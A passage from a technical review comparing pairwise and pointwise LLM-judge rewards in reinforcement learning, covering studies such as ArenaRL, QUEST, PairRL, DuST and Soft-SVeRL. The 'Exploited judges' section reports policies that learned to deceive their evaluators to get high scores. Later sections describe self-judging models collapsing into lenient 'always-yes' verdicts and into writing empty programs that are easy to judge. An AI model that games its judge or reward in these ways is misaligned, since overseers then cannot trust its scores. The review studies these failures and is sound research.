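The research column gives win rates among completed answers, and the column beside it gives the share of queries completed. There were 100 research queries, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on only 17 answers. Multiplying the two columns gives wins as a share of all queries: about 4% for GRPO, 5% for GSPO and for fine-tuning alone, and 64% for ArenaRL. Much of the gap comes from how often the agent finished. Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing answers mainly to attempts that overran the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

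All three methods used the same judge model and rubrics, but the pointwise judge read only the final answers, while the pairwise judge also read the reasoning and the tool calls. An agent whose judge reads its tool calls may learn to search better whether the judging is pointwise or pairwise, so the table doesn't show the effect of comparison alone.

The paper also doesn't report matching the number of judge calls between the two methods. With sixteen candidates, the seeded tournament takes 30 comparisons, or 60 calls because the judge sees each pair in both orders. Pointwise scoring takes 16 shorter calls. With 60 calls, the pointwise judge could have scored each candidate almost four times, and averaging four scores would halve the noise that is independent between calls. Zhang and colleagues blame this noise for the failure of pointwise training, so the paper lacks an obvious control,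 which is repeated scoring.

With groups of two candidates, ArenaRL reached 20.8% on travel planning, 4.4 points above the fine-tuned starting model. In a group of two, ranks and standardised scores are equivalent unless the scores tie. Any benefit over scores at that size must therefore come from the judge picking the better candidate more often, or picking one where the scores would tie, rather than from replacing scores with ranks.

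Qwen3-Max, whose verdicts were the policy's reward in ArenaRL, was also one of the two evaluators. Two results suggest that the gains do not come only from fitting the policy to that judge. The evaluators' verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, and ArenaRL also led on the writing benchmarks, where judges score each text separately.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, keeps the tournament but has the judge name the steps that decided each comparison as well as the winner. If the candidate's advantage is positive, training increases it for those steps, to at most double, and steps named in later rounds are weighted more heavily because the opponents there are stronger. The baselines include both pointwise and pairwise rewards, with the same policy model and judge. But the ArenaRL baseline went straight into reinforcement learning, while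 the other trained baselines were fine-tuned first, so they did not all start from the same point.

### The strength of the opponent

Pairwise judging takes less compute when every candidate is compared with the same opponent. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) settled on a version of this method for rewarding research reports after two other attempts failed.

Xie and colleagues began with pointwise scoring, in which the judge marked each criterion in a rubric as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). About half the reports scored close to 1 overall, so the reward barely distinguished good reports from poor ones. They suspect that a judge tends to give high marks when it has nothing to compare a report against.

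They then compared each report with one from a stronger teacher model and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy lost nearly every time, so almost all rewards were 0. A group with equal rewards provides no learning signal in GRPO. If a policy wins 2% of its comparisons and never ties, 85% of groups of eight contain only losses. Against an equally strong opponent, again without ties, fewer than 1% of groups have eight identical results.

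The final design keeps a strong reference report but records the margin. The judge sees the candidate and the reference together and rates both from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A weighted sum gives each report a total J between 0 and 1, and the comparison score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{J_{\text{candidate}}}{J_{\text{candidate}} + J_{\text{reference}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the candidate equals the reference. For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues convert the score into one of five reward levels. The third column below, derived from the formula, shows what each level requires.

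| Comparison score | Reward | Candidate's total as a share of the reference's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 100% or more |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 90% to 100% |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 | 82% to 90% |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 | 74% to 82% |
| Below 0.425 | 0 | Below 74% |

A report that loses narrowly now gets a higher reward than one that loses badly, so a group of eight reports can still provide a training signal when all of them lose. Each candidate needs only one comparison, so the number of comparisons grows linearly with the number of candidates. The levels also filter out very small differences in score, which are likely to be noise.

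An opponent is therefore most useful when it is close to the policy's own level, or when the judge's verdict includes how far apart the two are. Opponents from the same group are automatically close in strength, and so is the anchor in *ArenaRL*, because the current policy writes it. A fixed reference becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once most candidates match it, they all receive the top reward, and in *QUEST* only a separate check of the report's citations still distinguishes them.

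This evidence concerns how the rewards were distributed and doesn't measure how much better a policy became under one scheme than under another. The last scheme also used a much finer scale than the three levels of the first, which might have relieved some of the crowding even without a reference report. Pairs also didn't help when Xie and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preferred and rejected reports without computing a reward for each. Training was unstable and the reports did not improve. They suggest that long reports differ in too many ways for a small gap in rubric scores to mean that one is really better.

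### Exploited judges

A fine-grained reward is of little use if the policy learns to exploit the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues tested for this with a stronger reference judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to judge using gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, used these smaller judges to reward a policy during training, and then evaluated the policy with gpt-oss-120b. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's fall, the policy is exploiting the training judge.

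Most of the experiments used pointwise scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward from the training judge, while the reference judge rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. Neither penalizing drift from the starting model nor giving the judge a rubric for each request prevented it.

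With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one such policy and found that it had learned to deceive its evaluators instead of answering well, using the same strategy every time. The strategy also worked on the reference judge, even after they rewrote that judge's instructions to guard against it. A high score from a stronger judge is therefore weak evidence of quality when the training judge learned from that stronger judge.

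A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers did not predict how well the policies trained with it would do. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, but the reference judge's scores for the policies trained with it collapsed. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, and the policies trained with it kept improving. Ordinary answers don't include the kind a policy learns to produce after a thousand training steps that reward it for exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

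Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairwise judges and win-rate rewards and found the same pattern. The policy exploited the non-reasoning judge, although that judge had agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs. Training with the reasoning judge, which had 94.8% agreement, produced a policy that scored highly through deception. Because pairwise training took six times as long, this part of the study covers only one policy model and one size of judge.

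Comparing candidates with one another therefore gave no protection against tricks that fool the judge. A candidate that fools the judge wins its comparisons, and its high win rate earns it a high reward. Once the whole group uses the trick, the candidate that uses it best gets the highest reward.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a policy's answers with those of a baseline model, the policy trained with a pointwise reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing and 39.1% on hard prompts. The policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% and 86.2%. These differences can't be attributed to the judging format alone, because the pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the pointwise judge had 4 billion. Arena-Hard also uses pairwise judging, the format that the second policy had learned to exploit. Both policies owed their scores to deception, so the 47-point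 gap on hard prompts doesn't measure how useful their answers are.

### Comparing only what the tests cannot separate

One way to limit the damage is to use automatic tests to determine which candidates are right, and the judge only to separate candidates with the same test result. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, called Behavioral Self-Rewarding, to agents that repair software.

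An agent receives 1 if its repair passes the project's tests and 0 otherwise. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them, even if one agent found the faulty file and another did not. Wu and colleagues have the current policy compare the failed attempts and choose the one that made more progress towards a fix. The policy is not trained to judge. When judging, it sees a shortened log of each attempt and the correct repair, which the agent never sees while it works.

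For each pair, the judge names a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. It compares every pair when fewer than five attempts failed. In larger groups it usually compares only some of the pairs, such as 20 of 28 when eight attempts failed. A Bradley–Terry model, weighted by the strength of the preferences, turns the verdicts into scores. The method sets scores near the average to zero, so that weak preferences have no effect, and rescales the rest to between −0.15 and +0.15. It then adds the resulting scores to the test reward.

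A failed attempt can therefore earn at most 0.15, while a successful one earns 1. The judge's preferences cannot give a wrong repair a higher reward than a right one, as they could if the reward were a plain win rate. When only one attempt in eight succeeds, the best failure can receive a slightly positive advantage because the average reward is 0.125. With two or more successes, the average is at least 0.25, and training discourages every failure.

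On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the extra reward improved results for both sizes of policy.

| Policy and training length | Accuracy, tests only | Accuracy with comparisons | Pass@3, tests only | Pass@3 with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 45.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 48.8% | 50.6% |

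The gains are small, and the standard deviations across three evaluation runs (0.5 to 1.7 points) don't include variation between training runs. But accuracy and pass@3 also rose in all three settings on two other benchmarks. Random rewards of the same size did not help (accuracy was 30.9% and pass@3 fell to 42.8%), so the content of the verdicts seems to matter.

The results also depended on which attempts the judge compared. When it ranked only successful attempts, accuracy was 32.0% and pass@3 was 44.0%, a point below training on tests alone. Ranking both successful and failed attempts gave 33.1% and 44.6%. These differences are also small, but they fit the concern that forcing the judge to choose between correct answers discourages some of them for no good reason.

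Judging added about 20% to the training time. The 14-billion-parameter policy trained with comparisons reached 33.2% accuracy after 270 steps, while the tests-only policy reached 32.1% after 400. The tests-only run had 48% more steps, so the extra time spent judging doesn't easily explain the gain. Pass@3 was 46.6% for both. Wu and colleagues note that they did not run a fully compute-matched comparison.

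The study doesn't establish whether comparisons work better than scores as rewards. Wu and colleagues also graded each attempt separately against a rubric and saw no clear improvement, but those runs were preliminary and untuned. The main comparison is between tests alone and tests plus a judge that is given the correct repair, so some of the benefit may come from access to that repair.

### Comparisons that supply the criteria

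*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested the two formats more directly. Its method, RLCE, trains a model without human labels to interpret human behaviour. The tasks include recognising sentiment and humour in video clips and following preferences a user stated earlier in a conversation.

For each pair of different answers in a group of four, a frozen copy of the starting model writes tests that would favour one answer over the other. If a speaker says "Nice job" and the two answers are praise and sarcasm, a tone of voice that contradicts the words would favour sarcasm, but a smile would be a poor test because it is possible in both cases. The frozen model then checks each test separately against the clip or conversation, without seeing the answers. An answer's score is the share of its supporting tests that hold minus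 the share of its opposing tests that hold. The answer with the highest score earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

To isolate the pairwise step, Ong and colleagues replaced it with tests written for each answer separately. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.6% on IntentQA, where the model explains why people in a video act as they do, and from 77.8% to 68.5% on PrefEval, which tests whether it follows the user's preferences. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the main experiments, RLCE's standard deviation across three runs was 1.6 points on IntentQA and 3.3 on PrefEval, so only the PrefEval drop is large compared with the usual variation. The replacement also changed how the reward was assigned, because the pairwise version picked one winner while the pointwise version rewarded any answer that passed most of its tests.

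When Ong and colleagues kept the tests fixed instead of writing new ones for the policy's latest answers, accuracy on PrefEval fell to 46.6%, about 31 points below the full method. Switching to pointwise tests lowered accuracy by 9 points, so keeping the tests up to date mattered more in this experiment than writing them for pairs.

RLCE also beat a plain pointwise judge, in which the same frozen model answered yes or no to whether each answer was correct. Averaged over three runs, RLCE scored 58.5 against 57.3 on IntentQA, 70.9 against 67.4 on sentiment, 69.5 against 60.4 on humour and 75.4 against 46.7 on PrefEval. But the plain judge makes one decision per distinct answer, while RLCE writes and checks at least two tests for every pair of answers. As the number of tests behind a verdict grew from 1 to 12, its accuracy rose from 54% to 69% on sentiment and from 56% to 66% on humour. Guessing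 between the two possible labels would give 50%. RLCE's gains over the plain judge therefore reflect the extra judging as well as the different method.

### The case for keeping scores

Pointwise scoring takes less compute than pairwise judging, so a developer can use larger groups. The results of *ArenaRL* suggest that larger groups help, even when the ranking is rougher. On travel planning, a full round-robin among eight candidates, which takes 28 comparisons, gave a win rate of 32.9%. The seeded tournament among sixteen, which takes 30 comparisons, gave 41.8%, although the policy had to write twice as many attempts. Pointwise scoring allows still larger groups with a still rougher ranking, and whether it would gain as much depends on how noisy its scores are.

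Pointwise scores also fit more easily into a training system. In *QUEST*, evaluating an attempt took about four minutes on average and sometimes half an hour, so Xie and colleagues sent each attempt for evaluation as soon as it was finished. This works when a candidate's reward doesn't depend on the rest of its group. A knockout among sixteen candidates can't start until all of them are finished and seeded, and its four rounds must then run one after another.

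Pointwise scores can be compared across training steps as long as the judge stays the same. Win rates within a group always average ½, so the average can't show whether the policy is improving, and Liu and colleagues had to track progress by comparing their policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Pointwise scores also can't form cycles, whereas a pairwise judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In a knockout tournament, which of the three wins then depends on how they are paired.

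Averaging over a pointwise judge's possible scores can reduce ties without showing the judge a second candidate. Liu and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the judge gave it, and used the average instead of the single score the judge would output. If the judge gives 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 9, the result is 8.4, which separates candidates that would otherwise tie at 8. Neither this averaging nor a pairwise comparison by the same judge corrects a systematic bias.

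Hybrid methods such as IRPO and the Thinking Reward Model train the judge on pairs of answers but have it score one answer at a time, as older Bradley–Terry reward models do. Comparisons are needed only while training the judge, so each candidate takes only one judge call during policy training. However, the judge can't use one candidate to find a mistake in another, which may be where direct comparison helps most.

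| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What it measured | Pass@N in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaRL, by Zhang and colleagues | Tournament ranks or pointwise scores; also whether the judge read the reasoning and tool calls | Judge model and rubrics | Win rate against a reference; writing scores | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning or non-reasoning judge, in each format; judge size differs between the Arena-Hard results shown | Reference judge; eight candidates per group | Reference judge's verdicts; Arena-Hard | No |
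| QUEST, by Xie and colleagues | Three-level scores, win or loss against a teacher, or graded margin against a reference | Type of task | How the rewards were distributed | No |
| Behavioral Self-Rewarding, by Wu and colleagues | Tests alone or tests plus comparisons | Policy model and number of training steps | Share of software tasks solved | Pass@3 |
| RLCE, by Ong and colleagues | Evidence tests for pairs or for single answers; also the rule for assigning rewards | Starting model and frozen judge | Accuracy on IntentQA and PrefEval | No |

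## Training experiments in which one model learns to solve and to judge

In most of the experiments so far, a candidate's reward depended on a judge's verdict. When a task has an answer key, a developer can use the key to reward solutions and train the policy to judge as a second task. The policy then solves problems and judges its own solutions, with a separate reward for each task. After training, it can act as its own verifier.

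### Pointwise versions from 2025

Reinforcement learning on mathematics produces many solutions already marked right or wrong. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) also used these marks to train the model to judge solutions. The model is shown a problem and one of its own solutions, and is asked whether the solution is correct. A second term in the training objective, weighted by a coefficient λ, trains it to answer "Yes" or "No" correctly, using supervised learning on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. At test time, the probability the model assigns to "Yes" is the solution's score.

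The effect on solving depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With Leave-One-Out PPO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, a larger λ raised judging accuracy from about 50% (chance level) to about 80%, and pass@1 was highest near λ = 1. With GRPO, judging improved by the same amount, but pass@1 fell from about 54% to 35%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the solver's advantages larger, which gives solving more weight, so it doesn't explain the drop in pass@1.

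In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the judging by reinforcement learning as well. In their method, RISE, the policy writes a critique of one solution and scores that solution, earning a reward if the score matches the automatic checker's. Solving performance hardly changed, with the average over five mathematics benchmarks rising from 24.0% to 24.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 41.7% to 42.9% for one with 7 billion.

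Judging accuracy rose far more, from 26.8% to 74.5% for the smaller model and from 46.6% to 69.2% for the larger. But about 76% of the smaller model's solutions are wrong, so a judge that called every solution wrong could be right about 76% of the time. For the larger model, such a judge would be right about 57% of the time, so the 69.2% is better evidence of skill.

### How V1-PairRL works

Singh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two formats. They trained one model with pairwise judging (V1-PairRL) and another with pointwise judging (V1-PointRL). Both maximise the same kind of sum:

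$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda J_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

For each programming problem, the policy writes four programs. A program earns 1 if it passes every unit test and 0 otherwise, and a response in the wrong format also earns 0. The solver's reward is the same in both arms.

The policy then judges programs it has just written. In PointRL it reads one program and rates it from 1 to 10. In PairRL it reads two and rates both. Each rating is rescaled to a number v between 0 and 1, and the truth y is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. The judging rewards are

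$$\text{PointRL:}\quad r = \mathbb{1}\big[|v-y|\le 0.2\big]\,(1-|v-y|)$$

$$\text{PairRL:}\quad r = \frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big[|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\big]\,(1-|v_i-y_i|)$$

The term in square brackets equals 1 when the rating is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise. A rating therefore earns a reward only if it is at least 0.8 for a correct program or at most 0.2 for an incorrect one.

PairRL's pairwise reward checks each program's rating against whether that program is correct and averages the two results, without requiring the model to choose the better program. The model can rate two correct programs 10 each and earn the full reward, so PairRL avoids the forced choices between equally good candidates that distort win-rate rewards.

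The arms differ in what the judge reads. The PairRL judge sees two programs together, and at least one is always right because Singh and colleagues discard pairs of two wrong programs. If one program in a group of four is right, three pairs remain, and half the programs in those pairs are right, compared with a quarter of the whole group. The judge can also learn that when one program is clearly wrong, the other must be right, a hint that a pointwise judge doesn't get. This inference can fail at test time, when both programs may be wrong. A pairwise verdict also contains two ratings, so four verdicts give the PairRL judge eight graded ratings and the PointRL judge four.

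Each pair gets only one verdict, so the algorithm can't compare several verdicts on the same pair. Instead, it subtracts the average reward over verdicts on different pairs from each verdict's reward. An unremarkable verdict can therefore get a positive advantage because its pair is easy.

### Two ways the training can collapse

Without the 0.2 threshold, the judge drifts towards giving every program a middling score, which Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse. The table shows the reward for a pair of one correct and one incorrect program, assuming scores from 1 to 10 are rescaled linearly to 0 to 1.

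| Rating of the right program | Rating of the wrong program | Reward without the threshold | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lower risk of being badly wrong with a middle rating, but the average reward alone doesn't favour the middle. If a program has probability p of being right, a rating v gives an average reward of pv + (1 − p)(1 − v). This is linear in v, so the best rating is at one end of the scale unless p is exactly ½. When the evidence is weak, though, the incentive to commit to one end is small. At p = 0.6, the top rating gives 0.6 on average and the middle rating always gives 0.5. The threshold cuts the middle rating's reward to 0, which makes that incentive much stronger. PointRL needs the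 threshold too, because the model's ability to solve problems collapsed without it.

The threshold doesn't penalise a judge that gives every program a 10. Such a judge earns the full reward when both programs in a pair are correct and half the reward when only one is, so only the mixed pairs train it to score more strictly.

The second collapse is the empty solution loop. If the judge also trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the policy may begin to write empty or obviously broken programs, which are easy to judge correctly. Requiring every pair to contain a correct program removes the reward for recognising such failures.

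It is less clear how the loop starts. The judge's reward sets the advantage of the verdict, and nothing directly rewards the solver for writing an empty program, so the drift presumably comes through the weights that the two tasks share. Problems on which all four programs fail are a likely starting point, because the solver's rewards are equal there and cancel, which would leave judging as the only source of learning.

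### What PairRL gained

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with tests. Every arm sampled eight responses (rollouts) per problem. The ordinary RL baseline used all eight to write programs, while PairRL and PointRL used four to write programs and four to judge them. The number of responses was therefore equal across arms, though pairwise prompts are longer. For each arm, they kept the checkpoint with the best pass@1 on validation problems.

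At test time, each model wrote sixteen programs per problem and chose one. PairRL compared programs in pairs using the V1-Infer tournament, while PointRL scored each program separately, which took fewer judge calls.

| Comparison | LiveCodeBench-v5 | LiveCodeBench-v6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRL over PointRL, after selection | +6.5 points | +6.8 points | +7.3 points |
| PairRL over ordinary RL, pass@1 | +2.9 points | +2.7 points | +8.7 points |

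On LiveCodeBench-v5, PairRL reached 53.9% and PointRL 47.4%. The first row of the table combines the possible advantages of better programs, a better-trained judge and a better way of choosing. On CodeContests, PairRL was about 6 points ahead of PointRL in pass@1, before any selection. Most of its 7.3-point lead there may therefore come from writing better programs.

Singh and colleagues also tested PairRL and the ordinary RL model with the same pairwise selection method and the same number of calls. PairRL scored higher on all three benchmarks, by 3.6 points on one of the LiveCodeBench sets. It already led by nearly 3 points in pass@1 on the LiveCodeBench sets, so better judging from the training seems to have added only about a point there. A model trained only to solve can evidently use pairwise selection well too.

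The abstract of the March 2026 paper reports test-time gains of 7–9% over "standard RL and pointwise joint training". The three margins over PointRL all round to 7, so the 9 must come from the comparison with ordinary RL. The 3.6-point margin, where both models used pairwise selection, is below that range. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Singh and colleagues restate the gains as 3.8 to 10 points and extend them to mathematics and tasks without automatic checks.

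The March paper doesn't report pass@N for the trained models in the main text or the appendices, so readers can't calculate their selection gaps. The published figures can't show whether PairRL picks better from its pool or its pool contains a correct program more often. They also can't show whether the higher pass@1 came with a loss of rare correct solutions.

The benchmarks are small, and the margins over PointRL amount to about 18 problems out of 279, 9 out of 131 and 12 out of 165. All three margins are in the same direction, so they are less likely to be due to chance in the choice of problems. But the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, and two runs of one method can differ by a few points. The detailed results also cover only one model, which has 4 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve at both tasks. A larger model that already judges well may gain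 less.

The comparison appears to have no independent replication as of December 2026. *OmniVerifier-C1* (October 2026) also compares "pairwise" with "pointwise" verification, but its pairs consist of a generated image and the true image. The pairwise judge therefore sees the answer, while the pointwise judge has to work it out. Image generators trained on six game-based tasks progressed more steadily and generally reached higher final scores with pairwise verification. This supports giving a judge a reference, but it provides little evidence about comparing two candidates of unknown quality.

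### Why practice at judging might improve solving

PairRL's higher pass@1 is surprising because its solver had half as many attempts per problem as the baseline's. Singh and colleagues tried training the baseline for longer with fewer rollouts, but it didn't improve. They attribute PairRL's gain to what the model learns from judging.

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* by removing the reward for solving. In their method, DuST, a model writes 64 programs for each of about 10,000 competition problems, and tests mark each program right or wrong. DuST then splits the programs into groups of four and keeps only the groups that contain both right and wrong programs. The model ranks the programs in each group, and its reward is the share of right–wrong pairs in which it ranks the right program higher. Unlike PairRL's reward, this one depends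 on the order. It ignores pairs with the same test result, so it doesn't force a choice between equals either.

The models became better at writing programs, although training never rewarded them for it. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench-v6. In the fifth column, the trained model judges programs written by the untrained model, and in the last column, the trained model both writes and judges the programs.

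| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Best of 4, untrained | Best of 4, trained judge only | Best of 4, trained judge and solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4% | 68.5% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41.1% | 42.5% | 43.1% | 45.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8% | 49.1% | 55.0% | 58.8% | 59.4% |

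This design separates the effect of better judging from that of better solving, which the PairRL results don't. The trained judge accounts for most of the gain in best-of-4 accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, while the gain for the two larger Qwen models is split about evenly between judging and solving. The smallest differences are within the noise. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the programs in the runs with only a trained judge, yet its measured pass@1 was 47.0% instead of 45.8%.

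Qwen3-30B-Thinking reached a slightly higher pass@1 after learning to rank programs (68.3%) than after training directly on test results (67.1%), possibly because a ranking contains more information than a single pass or fail. When Jiao and colleagues rewarded the model only for putting a correct program first, pass@1 stayed at about 65–66%.

They also trained the model to imitate a much larger model's correct rankings. Its judging improved, but its pass@1 remained at 65.4%. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the skill carries over from judging to solving because of reinforcement learning. But the model learned from its own reasoning in the reinforcement learning run and from the larger model's reasoning in the imitation run, so the algorithm may not fully explain the difference.

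The benefit doesn't require pairs or rankings. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics purely as pointwise judges, deciding whether a single solution was right, and compared them with models trained purely to solve problems.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
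|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Averaged over six benchmarks, models trained to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, with shorter answers. But training a model to solve problems did little to improve its judging. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy in judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training as a judge raised it to 65.7%.

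The shorter answers suggest another explanation for PairRL's lead over ordinary RL. Singh and colleagues report that all their trained models reasoned at greater length and often reached the length limit, the ordinary RL model most of all. When a model ran out of space, they told it to answer at once and gave it another 2,000 tokens, so it had to answer from unfinished reasoning. Some of PairRL's gain in pass@1 may therefore come from its shorter answers, and the reported results don't separate this effect from a better understanding of what makes a program correct.

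Chen and colleagues' result weakens the case that pairwise judging is responsible for the better solving, as does Sareen and colleagues' finding that a simple "Yes" or "No" loss could raise pass@1. The main evidence that pairs add something is that PairRL scored about 6 points higher than PointRL in pass@1, but this was with one model on one benchmark, CodeContests.

### Fresh solutions or stored ones

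PairRL's judge trains on programs that the policy has just written. Singh and colleagues call this co-evolving training and consider it critical. To test this, they had the untrained model write eight programs per problem, then trained a second version to judge these stored programs while it learned to solve problems as before. With the same pairwise selection at test time, the version trained on fresh programs did better on all three benchmarks. They measured only the accuracy of the final choice, so training on stored programs may have hurt the judging, the solving or both.

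The RISE experiments suggest that using stored solutions instead of fresh ones in training harms judging more than solving. When Liu and colleagues used stored solutions from the last checkpoint of an ordinary RL run, the model solved problems about as accurately as with fresh solutions, but its accuracy at judging dropped markedly.

Jiao and colleagues found the opposite. Their model reached 68.3% pass@1 and 72.6% best-of-4 accuracy with stored programs, against 67.2% and 72.1% with fresh ones. They attribute the difference to the size of the stored pool. A pool of 64 programs for a hard problem usually includes some right and some wrong, while a handful of fresh attempts may all fail, leaving the judge nothing to rank.

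These results are compatible if stored solutions become outdated faster in PairRL and RISE than in DuST. PairRL and RISE reward solving directly, so their policies may soon make different mistakes from those in the stored set. DuST has no such reward, which may keep its policy closer to the model that wrote the stored programs. There is then a tradeoff between using fresh solutions and having a large pool with a good mix of right and wrong answers.

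When Jiao and colleagues alternated between solving and ranking every 50 steps, training became unstable and pass@1 ended at 66.9%, lower than with either task alone. But Chen and colleagues alternated between solving and pointwise judging, and did better than with solving alone. PairRL trains on both tasks in every step, and showed no sign of this instability once its two safeguards were in place.

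### When the policy's own verdicts are its reward

The methods above all rely on an answer key or unit tests to determine what is correct. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the policy's own verdicts determine the reward for its answers. Each task is an instruction with several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word, and a checklist turns each requirement into a yes-or-no question. The policy judges its own response pointwise by answering these questions, and the reward is the share of "yes" verdicts.

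A policy rewarded by its own judgments can raise its reward by writing better responses or by judging more leniently. Without safeguards, the policy became more lenient, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark that checks instruction following with fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. PairRL is less exposed to this collapse because lenient judging does not raise the solver's reward, and the judge loses reward whenever it passes a wrong program.

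Dash and colleagues made three additions that prevented the decline over their 100 training steps. First, they also trained the policy to judge, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses when repeated verdicts on them agreed strongly enough. Second, they penalized "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed the checklist overall. Third, they had the judge answer each question several times, which reduced noise.

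| Training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, strong penalty, three verdicts per question | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 76.3% |
| Eight verdicts per question | 77.0% |

The best version gained 3 points, but it needed labelled examples, and 100 steps are too few to show that it would avoid a collapse that took up to 400 steps to develop. When a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged the responses, the score reached 82.4% after 200 steps. When a frozen copy of the starting model was the judge, the score showed no gain after the same number of steps (73.8%). The starting model's verdicts were evidently too poor to learn from, even though freezing it kept them from becoming more lenient during training.

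A win-rate reward would remove one cause of this collapse, because a judge can't raise a group's average win rate by approving every answer. The judge could still learn to prefer whatever is easiest for the policy to write. Dash and colleagues didn't test comparisons.

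## What each kind of reward does to the diversity of candidates

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@N, the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct, which limits how often any judge can select a correct answer. Suppose training raises the policy's chance of solving one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers its chance on a harder problem from 5% to 0.5%. Average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to about 45%. With 64 candidates, the policy almost certainly solves the first problem both before and after training, but its chance on the second falls from 96% to 27%. Average pass@64 therefore drops from 98% to 64%, which a developer who tracked only pass@1 would miss.

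### Measures of diversity

Pass@N at large N is the measure most closely tied to test-time scaling. But it also rises when a policy becomes more accurate, and it doesn't measure whether the correct candidates differ from one another. Researchers therefore also use other measures. Several rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
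|---|---|---|
| Pass@N at large N | Problems with at least one correct candidate | Differences among the correct candidates |
| Distinct-2 | Share of two-word sequences that are not repeats | Meaning |
| Number of clusters | Groups of candidates with similar embeddings | Correctness |
| Equation-level diversity | Share of the expressions in a correct solution that no other correct solution contains | Problems with no correct solution |
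| Reward-space diversity | Average distance between candidates' scores on several criteria | Differences that the criteria don't cover |
| Judge-rated diversity | A language model's rating of how much the candidates differ | Correctness |

These measures often give conflicting results. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, removed parts of a diversity-seeking training method one at a time. When they cut the link between diversity and correctness, judge-rated diversity hardly changed (2.47 against 2.58 for the full method), but pass@16 fell from 66.5% to 60.7%. When they instead removed the part that measures how much ground the whole group covers, judge-rated diversity dropped much further, to 1.92, but pass@16 fell less, to 62.8%.

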